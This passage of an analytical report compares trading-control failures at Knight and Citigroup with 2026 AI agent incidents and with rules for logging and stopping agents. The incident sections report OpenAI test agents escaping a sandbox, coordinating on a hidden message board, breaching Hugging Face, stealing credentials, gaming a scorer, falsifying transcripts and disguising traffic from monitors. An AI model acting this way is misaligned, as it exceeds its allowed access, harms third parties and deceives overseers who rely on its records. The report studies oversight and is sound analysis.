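The market-access rule required controls of this kind, and Knight believed it complied. Its compliance staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the program that sent the orders malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, which was not the certification the rule required. The SEC accepts that this was a drafting mistake.

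Knight could also have learned more from its own records. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data for real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added a check of the test data to a list, which helped prevent the same mistake, but it did not ask whether other systems could send faulty orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). That is less than 3 per cent of what the faulty orders cost it. A larger fine would probably have added little deterrence, because the potential losses already gave Knight a strong reason to prevent such an event. The threat of a penalty could not make managers fix a danger they had failed to notice, just as the Brazilian audits did not reduce mismanagement.

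### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London subsidiary had more controls to block trades than Knight did, and some of them worked. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

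The amount then looked right on the screen. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one field should have shown the basket's value, but the price data it needed were missing. The software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million for a sale and carried on, although other fields showed the true total.

At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard limits, which a trader cannot override, and the rest from soft limits, whose warnings a trader can dismiss. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of British banks, counts 65 hard warnings among the 711. The trader dismissed the other 646 with one click. Another window showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the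 trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended basket | | $58 million |
| Basket entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the next system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the selling program | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended while selling was under way | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

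Automatic controls stopped $255 billion of the order before selling began, without anyone having to understand the mistake. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that divides orders into small pieces and sells them over the day. Traders use such programs to get better prices, but here the delay also meant that less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion had been sold when the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30. Even so, a broad index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

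The staff responsible for monitoring did not stop the sale. Within six seconds, the system had generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team responsible for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass them on. As the market fell, that desk phoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had answered.

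Citigroup's trader noticed the error at 9:07 on a screen that showed the desk's overall risk. Selling had started at about 8:56:40, so roughly ten of the fourteen minutes passed before anyone read the right record. The last three and a half were spent finding the order and trying several times to cancel it. A clearer screen might have helped Citigroup a great deal. Knight's staff saw the positions early but lost time deciding what to do, so they mainly needed an off switch and permission to use it.

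Assuming a constant rate of loss, Citigroup lost about $3.5 million a minute, so stopping after 5 minutes would have limited the loss to about $17 million. This estimate may be too low, because prices fell so fast at the beginning.

### Warnings that can be dismissed

The warnings at Citigroup were good evidence of an error. The intended basket would have averaged about $166,000 per stock, and many of the warnings were about single orders above $50 million, so a correct entry would have set off few of them, if any. This differs from the problem that the section on formal results described for gates with rare violations, where most warnings are false alarms and people may learn to ignore them. The window let the trader override all 646 soft warnings with the same button that would have overridden one.

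The most useful warning would have been about the basket's total value. Citigroup had a soft limit of $100 million on that total, and the order triggered it, but because price data were missing, the message showed only that the total could not be found. A gate can hold an order when data are missing, but this one left the decision to the trader.

Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit of $4 billion on the total value of a basket. The firm had introduced the limit in 2013 but never extended it to London. The FCA concluded that the limit would have cancelled the entire order. Regulators and the firm's own auditors had repeatedly criticised its trading controls since 2018, and the firm had corrected many of the problems they found. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million.

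A hard limit of $4 billion would not have stopped the trader from accidentally entering a $3.9 billion basket, 67 times the intended amount, and the resulting sale could have exceeded the $1.4 billion that Citigroup actually sold. A much lower limit would block more mistakes but also more legitimate trades, so someone would have to approve exceptions. If that person approved them as quickly as the trader dismissed the warnings, the hard limit would in practice be a soft one.

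### Why the comparison is imperfect

The audit trail and the gates serve different purposes. Regulators use the CAT to find manipulation, investigate suspicious trading and reconstruct events that cross many markets. The SEC did not design it to stop a broker's faulty program, so its inability to do so is not a failure. Price bands do not identify a trader who places small fake orders at ordinary prices.

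The controls that block trades also depend on records. Within eleven days of the mistaken order, Citigroup introduced the $4 billion basket limit in London, lowered the hard limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million, and tightened the control that suspends an order when the share's price moves too far. That control had once suspended orders at a 5 per cent move, but Citigroup had raised the threshold to 15 per cent during the turbulence of March 2020 and never reviewed it. Investigators needed the record of orders and prices to establish that the old threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

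But Citigroup's own records were enough for this, and the SEC reconstructed Knight's failure before the CAT existed. The case for a common database is stronger for an event like the flash crash, where no firm has more than a small part of the evidence. Even then, exchanges can impose a basic limit before investigators have the full explanation. US exchanges began to pause trading in individual shares in June 2010, more than three months before the investigators published their report.

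This evidence does not show how much harm either kind of rule prevents. The rules apply to the whole market, so there is no similar market without them for comparison, and trading has changed in many other ways since 2010. As with accident reports, the known cases are also mostly failures, because regulators do not publish a notice when a broker's software blocks an order with three extra zeros. A fairer estimate could start from brokers' own logs of blocked orders.

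## AI incidents of 2026: what the logs held and when they were read

Knight's staff saw the unwanted positions building up almost at once. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, attacked another company's computers for more than two days, and OpenAI only found out a week after the attack ended. Its systems had recorded the agents' messages and actions throughout.

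The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use it to obtain a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI ran every agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. It also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents could still reach one server inside OpenAI's research network, from which they installed software packages.

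### Warnings before the attack

According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other on the package server in May. One agent that couldn't reach a file it needed wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using this message board and noticed forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone stopped the runs.

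On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Staff traced the scan to the test and found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The log recorded the activity, and within a day people had read it and understood much of it. Most of the warnings in the accident reports did not get that far. In the readers' defence, agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe software, so a network scan is less alarming there than on an office computer, but no task called for a message board.

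The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic overloaded the server late on 4 July. Staff who investigated the outage found an unauthorized user account and scripts that let agents run commands on the server. They took the server offline on 5 July, replaced it with a rebuilt one and blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator access. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

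Agents regained internet access through the rebuilt server just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after it came online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as an admission that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

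### The attack of 11 to 13 July

The agents soon set up a new message board. Some suspected that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material about their test. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board.

Early on Saturday, 11 July, agents began extracting internal data from Hugging Face. By that afternoon they were running their own commands on its servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to be connected with hacking tests, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

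Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's account by the IT firm noze, counts 7,677 of them on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute. Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the attack, but the company did not raise their priority or combine them soon enough.

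Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security signals with flagging the break-in. The two accounts are compatible if the system made the connection late. Hugging Face shut the agents out on Monday 13 July. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

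At about 01:30 UTC on Sunday 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at once. The outside investigators who later studied the attack don't know why. They think an external process probably ended the runs, because the agents had not expected to run out of budget together. Nobody can therefore credit monitoring with the largest interruption of the attack. The remaining agents continued, and about 5,000 of the recorded actions date from 12 and 13 July.

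OpenAI's list of key events contains no alert between 5 July and 19 July. As far as its report shows, neither the messages on its server nor its agents' transcripts triggered an alert during the attack.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data.

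OpenAI eventually found the answer through an alert about something else. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual use of accounts connected with the package server. Agents were breaking further into OpenAI's own network, and they continued while staff investigated.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal more credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords |
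| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine that runs the package server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve a task that the test had actually set |
| 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the test runs |

Monitoring did lead to a stop here, after five hours and 34 minutes. OpenAI's report does not break this time down into reading, deciding and acting. Much of the damage in the table came after the alert, so a faster response would have prevented it even with the same log.

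In the early hours of 20 July, OpenAI staff closed 311 parts of the package server that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Later that day, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because its attacker had taken them. Its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's server. The two companies' records matched, so they had likely been investigating the same incident. OpenAI said so publicly the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

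### Reading 70,000 messages

OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attacking agents used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

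The records let the researchers follow individual agents. One agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on the board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work to hundreds of others. Agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other. When one of them showed that it could read Hugging Face's internal files, hundreds dropped other projects, and over 90 per cent of those already active on the board joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

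Even so, investigators with the same kind of record disagreed about the agents' goal, though nobody seriously disputes what the agents did. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, often many millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, do much of the reading. This used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. One of the model's analyses missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third described an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. The researchers did not catch the model lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

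Hugging Face first gave the attack log to commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The agents had also disguised much of their traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that analysts recovered after decoding it. The rest were in the log, but a monitor that searched for plain text would have missed them.

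### A check that did not exist

The agents' beliefs about the record strongly influenced the attack. Within hours of setting up the main message board, they had worked out how to compute the flags without solving the tasks, and submitting those flags would have earned full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scoring model would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each flag, although OpenAI ran no such check.

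The section on audits discussed whether expecting a check could deter an AI agent. Here it changed the agents' behaviour, since they held back flags they thought the scorer would reject, but it did not stop them from cheating. They looked for ways to fool the imagined scorer, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. If they had known that nobody was checking, they might have handed in the computed flags and had much less reason to attack anyone. In a milder parallel, the Javanese officials hired more relatives under audit.

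This is one episode with models that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and there was no comparison group of agents that expected to go unchecked. The only penalty the agents expected was lost marks. An agent that expected someone to shut it down might behave better or worse.

Many agents tried to falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents were clearly interested in doing so. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent succeeded in making the transcript differ from what had happened. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones, because good falsification would be hard to see.

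OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the monitors use a different record, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Even a small falsification could matter for a gate that relies on provenance.

Investigators could discover the falsification because agents had to set it up through actions that the transcript recorded. The agents also made no effort to hide their reasoning, and often wrote that they intended to deceive the scorer. Investigators may not be able to rely on such openness in later models, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better at controlling what its reasoning reveals.

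### Longer delays

Other incidents of 2026 took months to become known. One, on 18 June, involved OpenAI's agents and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in incidents going back to April. In September Google confirmed an incident from a test in May.

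The table puts these beside the events at OpenAI. "Unknown" marks a point that the dates and reports described here do not settle.

| Incident | Date of action | What the record held | First read, and by whom | What stopped it | When those affected learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents exchange notes and reach the internet | 12–26 May | Notes on the package server | Around 26 May, an internal team | Unknown | Unknown |
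| OpenAI: agents take over the package server | 26 June | Network scans, new accounts, scripts | 27 June, on-call staff after an alert | Staff took the server offline on 5 July, after an outage | 6 July (the maker of the server software) |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Messages, transcripts, Hugging Face's security logs | By 13 July, Hugging Face; 20 July, OpenAI | Hugging Face cut access; many agents had already stopped, cause unknown | Hugging Face found it itself and learned the source on 20 July |
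| OpenAI: agents break further into its own network | 19 July | Unusual account activity | 19 July, staff after an alert | Staff stopped the test runs | The same day (OpenAI itself) |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI knew in August | Unknown | 10 September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; public on 30 July |
| Google: test incident | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; Google confirmed it in September |
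| OpenAI: training run | 20 September | A query to an outside chatbot | Unknown | OpenAI stopped the run | Unknown |

At least 44 days passed before OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident. Another 10 to 40 days passed before the Australian government knew, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay. The second had nothing to do with the log, because OpenAI already had the information but had not yet given it to the government.

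The companies may have found all three of these older cases by searching their logs months later, or they may have noticed some of them early and announced them late. The long delays fit both explanations, and only the date when someone first read the logs could distinguish them. That date is known for the attack on Hugging Face, which was discovered through an alert and the investigation that followed.

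On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training got past a network filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. OpenAI also paused a model built for long tasks, then introduced monitoring of whole sequences of actions, which can catch a series of steps that each look harmless. In both cases OpenAI stopped the system first and could study the record afterwards, the reverse of what Knight did.

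### Pauses and corrections

After 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and removed the package server from the research environment the agents had used. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything running on that family of research models, but six days later it found another version still in use. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once, which its staff evidently needed in July.

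OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to more of its training and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last rule, under which doubt now leads to a pause, is probably the most important correction. On 27 June the staff had an alert and a fairly good explanation of it, and they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The FAA treated the 737 MAX in much the same way. If a monitor had caught the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and everyone had met the targets, the pause would have come about an hour later, three days before the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face.

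OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It extended this monitoring after studying the incident, so the claim has the same weakness as Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash. The report also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because OpenAI launches tens of thousands of agents at a time and expects staff to pause work whenever they are in doubt.

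OpenAI is also using records from before the attack to change how it trains models. When it reviewed old training runs, it found that cheating and attempts to explore forbidden parts of the system had increased during the runs that produced the research model. Some of these actions had earned the model a reward. The test also encouraged this behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's attempts, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI could have found the increases earlier, since the training transcripts already existed.

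In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products reduced agents' attempts to break into systems by a factor of more than 100. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky tool calls before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. Both safeguards existed in July, but the agents in the test ran without them.

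At the end of September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described OpenAI's decision to call off the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI used records of the model's behaviour to keep it from the public, but the decision did not undo anything the model had done in the tests.

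### Who writes the account

The public depends almost entirely on OpenAI's word for what the alerts led to. Wijk and colleagues could study the agents only up to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, investigation and response, so they could not check why staff let the test continue on 27 June or what happened in the five and a half hours on 19 July. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

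The investigators took no payment apart from the computing credits, but they say that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about the text. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access the NTSB gets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants independent investigations to cover the causes of an incident and the planned remedies, and accepts that this could take weeks or months.

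Hugging Face's account is a partial check on OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had its own logs and no reason to protect OpenAI. The two timelines broadly agree. But Hugging Face was itself affected, and noze points out that no independent forensic examination has confirmed its account.

No count of the incidents in 2026 can be complete. An incident becomes public only if a system records it, someone reads the record, and a company or victim discloses it. OpenAI's agents first left a file on the package server on 20 April, and the public learned of it in August because the later attack had prompted an investigation. A similar incident that never reached another company might have stayed in the logs, and if no system had recorded it, even a thorough search would have found nothing.

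Wijk and colleagues estimated that the transcripts held a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. This method worked because the agents had left traces both on the board and in the transcripts. When an agent acts on an outside website, the second record belongs to the website's owner, who may not know that there is anything to look for.

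## What laws require and what deployed AI agents provide

OpenAI decided for itself when an alert must lead to a pause. In the European Union, the AI Act will soon determine part of this for some systems. It requires logs and separately requires that people be able to intervene, so even a company with excellent logs must build a way to stop its system.

Both duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. An agent that answers customers' emails probably isn't high-risk, so the leak of B's address would mainly concern data protection law.

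### The duty to log and the duty to allow a stop

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically in logs throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system after its sale and monitor its operation. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

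Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

| Duty | Who has it | Would records alone be enough? |
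|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | Yes |
| Keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | Yes |
| Let people understand the system and interpret its output (Article 14) | Provider | Partly, if people can read the records during use |
| Let people override or reverse an output (Article 14) | Provider | No |
| Let people interrupt the system (Article 14) | Provider | No |
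| Appoint competent people with authority to oversee it (Article 26) | Deployer | No |
| Monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a risk (Article 26) | Deployer | No, but a log can supply the reason to suspend |

Suppose an agent screens 400 job applications and emails a rejection every ten seconds. After five minutes, a recruiter notices that it has treated part-time work as unemployment. If the recruiter presses a stop button, 30 people have received a wrong or doubtful rejection, and the remaining emails are not sent. If the employer had only a log, the agent would continue for about another hour. The employer could then use the log to find everyone affected and apologize.

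The Act does not specify how quickly a person must intervene, and it does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. A system could have a working stop function and still irreversibly send an email two seconds after drafting it. A regulator might object to such a design because Article 14 requires safeguards in proportion to a system's risks and autonomy.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exemptions in areas such as policing and border control. Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who checked the result, so an inspector can verify afterwards that this gate was in use.

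Article 12 has no comparable list of fields for AI agents. A provider could record every tool call but omit who approved it, and Nian and colleagues proved that an approval rule cannot be checked from such logs. Technical standards may eventually specify the fields. For now, a provider that wants useful logs has to decide what to record by anticipating the questions an inspector will ask.

Breaches of these duties can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

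Different rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, correctly points out that Article 55 does not mention a red button. A provider may still need one to reduce a risk, however.

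### Which duties a gate can enforce

Many duties in law and company policy are too broad to turn directly into software. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a method for deciding which duties a gate should enforce while an agent is running, and which belong in the system's design, a human decision or a later audit.

The method first rewrites a duty as seven items:

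⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

For a rule that a human must approve purchases above €5,000, these could be:

- a, who acts: the purchasing agent
- x, the kind of action: placing an order
- r, what the rule protects: the company's money
- φ, the condition: the price exceeds €5,000
- δ, the decision: hold the order and ask a human
- ε, the evidence: the approver's name, the time and the approved order
- o, the owner of the rule: the head of purchasing

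Koch then asks whether a program can observe everything relevant before the action, whether the rule is exact, and whether applying it takes little ethical or social judgement. A gate is also more suitable if the harm is hard to undo and the gate would leave clear evidence of its decision. If the harm appears only afterwards, or people could easily correct it, an audit may be enough.

Here are four of the duties that Koch rates for an imaginary purchasing agent.

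| Duty | Suitability for a gate | How to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Send orders only to approved suppliers | High | Before the act: compare the supplier's number with a list |
| Get human approval above €5,000 | High | Before the act: hold the order until someone approves it |
| Keep every change attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Record during the act, then check the record in an audit |
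| Rank suppliers fairly, explainably and in a way they can challenge | Low | Audit the rankings and let people review exceptions |

An agent could get around the approval rule by splitting a €9,000 purchase into two orders of €4,500, because a gate that checked each order separately would release both. If the gate had a record of earlier orders, it could add them up and hold the second one. Koch writes that tests of the method should measure, among other things, its ability to consider such sequences.

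The logging duty is partly enforceable too. A gate can hold an order until the logging program has written an entry, but only a review can establish whether the entry contains enough to replay the purchase.

Fairness is much harder to enforce one decision at a time. In the recruitment example, a single rejected application may look reasonable even if the agent consistently undervalues part-time work. An auditor can find this pattern by comparing hundreds of decisions. The employer could instead require every shortlist to include at least one part-time worker, which a gate could check, but this might leave most of the unfairness in place. Koch warns that such rules can narrow a broad requirement into something misleading.

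Classifying a duty as one for audit means that no one has found an exact rule that would prevent the harm without losing much of the duty's meaning. The classification doesn't make the first harm acceptable. If the harm is also irreversible, an organisation may need to have a person decide each case or keep the agent away from the task.

Koch has proposed this method but has not tested whether it leads to better decisions than an ordinary design review. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and others might reasonably disagree about the middle cases, but it would be hard to argue that a gate can test for fairness as easily as it can compare a price with €5,000.

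### What governments advise about agents

Three documents from 2026 address agents more specifically than the EU's law does. None of them is binding.

The earliest is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released on 30 April (NSA, 2026). The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data. They also recommend control points for live monitoring and interruption, human approval of decisions, and auditing and reversal afterwards. Under the guidance, the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval and must not leave that choice to the agent.

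The six agencies openly acknowledge that logs have weaknesses. In one of their examples, an agent that installs security updates can write to almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies therefore want organisations to deny agents write access to logs and to require human approval for any request to delete a log.

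In another example, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The log correctly identifies the agent that made each change, so the entries look legitimate and the company takes longer to discover the attack. Tamper-evident logging would not help, because nobody has altered an entry. The company would need narrower permissions, or a gate that checks where the instruction came from.

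ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that logs can become too large and repetitive to read, that agents may work faster than people can monitor them, and that tools may act outside a monitor's coverage. They advise operators to set up automatic controls that pause an agent or restrict its permissions when it behaves unusually. This can nearly eliminate the time spent reading logs and deciding how to respond, but false alarms will interrupt work.

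Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, published further advice on 20 August, after the summer's incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says formal guidance will replace this interim advice. The NCSC wants organisations to log and monitor agents, but also to be able to halt them immediately. Ending an agent's own program may leave other parts working, so organisations may have to cut its network access and its connection to the computers that run its model.

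In an August statement from the NCSC, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough". That is close to ISACA's position in the first section, but the NCSC's remedy includes both records and ways to intervene.

The August advice also covers outsiders whom an agent might affect. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, an organisation should make it as easy as possible for others to recognise its agents' activity as its own. A clear label would have helped Hugging Face, which spent days not knowing whose agents had attacked it. With a label, a victim can call the right company, but that company still needs a way to stop the agent.

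The third document is the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government institutes and academics. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. It lists auditability under design and development, and interruptibility (the ability to halt an agent) under operation and monitoring. Human oversight is a principle separate from both.

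Under this division, an organisation that followed the principles could not use an audit log as evidence of interruptibility. Bengio and colleagues add that the practices and evidence behind the ten principles vary considerably in maturity, so people may agree on a principle without knowing how to implement it reliably. They also list real-time monitoring and intervention among their research priorities. Part of the difficulty is that AI systems now help to oversee other AI systems, which can leave the people in charge unable to verify the oversight.

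| | Records | Stopping an agent | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cyber agencies, April | Detailed logs that agents cannot change | Human interruption and automatic pauses | Narrow permissions and low-risk tasks |
| Singapore Consensus, July | Auditability as a separate principle | Interruptibility as a separate principle | Shared practices and open research problems |
| NCSC, August | Logging as part of security work | Immediate halt, including network and model connections | Containing an agent that gets past its safeguards |

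The United States has since added a reporting category called the control incident. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes voluntary practices that NIST and two US security agencies published on 16 October. The practices define a control incident as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or oversight without anyone having instructed it to do so. A shared definition could make incidents easier to compare, but the practices mainly concern training and testing advanced agents, so they would not give a complete count of failures in ordinary offices.

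### Proposals for an off switch

Two days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them, as IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* explains. Developers would also have to slow down, suspend or shut down systems that risked causing catastrophic damage, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

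A Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would also provide for emergency shutdowns. An attempt to pass it by a fast-track procedure failed on 16 September. Eight days later, Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name. Another House proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST develop standards and guidance for controlling agents. When ITPro published its report, it thought it could be months before the president signed any such bill.

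As a first step, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order asking experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks that the shutoffs work, according to an opinion article in Gulf News. The checks are sensible because without them a company could discover during an emergency that its shutoff stops only part of the system. The order doesn't establish that a reliable shutoff exists.

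The British government rejected a kill-switch amendment from Lord Clement-Jones. It objected that the country could not simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

One practical objection critics have raised to these proposals is that other services may depend on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight. A small company that uses a single model for all its work would probably suffer more than a large one that can switch to another. The risk of disruption is a good argument for clear thresholds and backup plans, and for being able to stop one agent or one dangerous function without shutting down everything else.

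It is also unclear who should have the power to shut down an agent, a question IT Brew raises about vendors and their customers' heads of technology. A vendor can see warning signs across thousands of customers, while a customer such as a hospital knows what will happen if its own system suddenly stops. Each could have a switch for the part it runs, but they would need to agree beforehand on who decides when they disagree. Otherwise, arguing over authority would delay intervention.

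A company can shut down a model on its own computers, but not a copy that someone else has downloaded. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and many kinds of network, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. This rules out a single switch for every AI system, but not a switch for the agents that a company runs itself, which are the ones it can most reasonably be responsible for.

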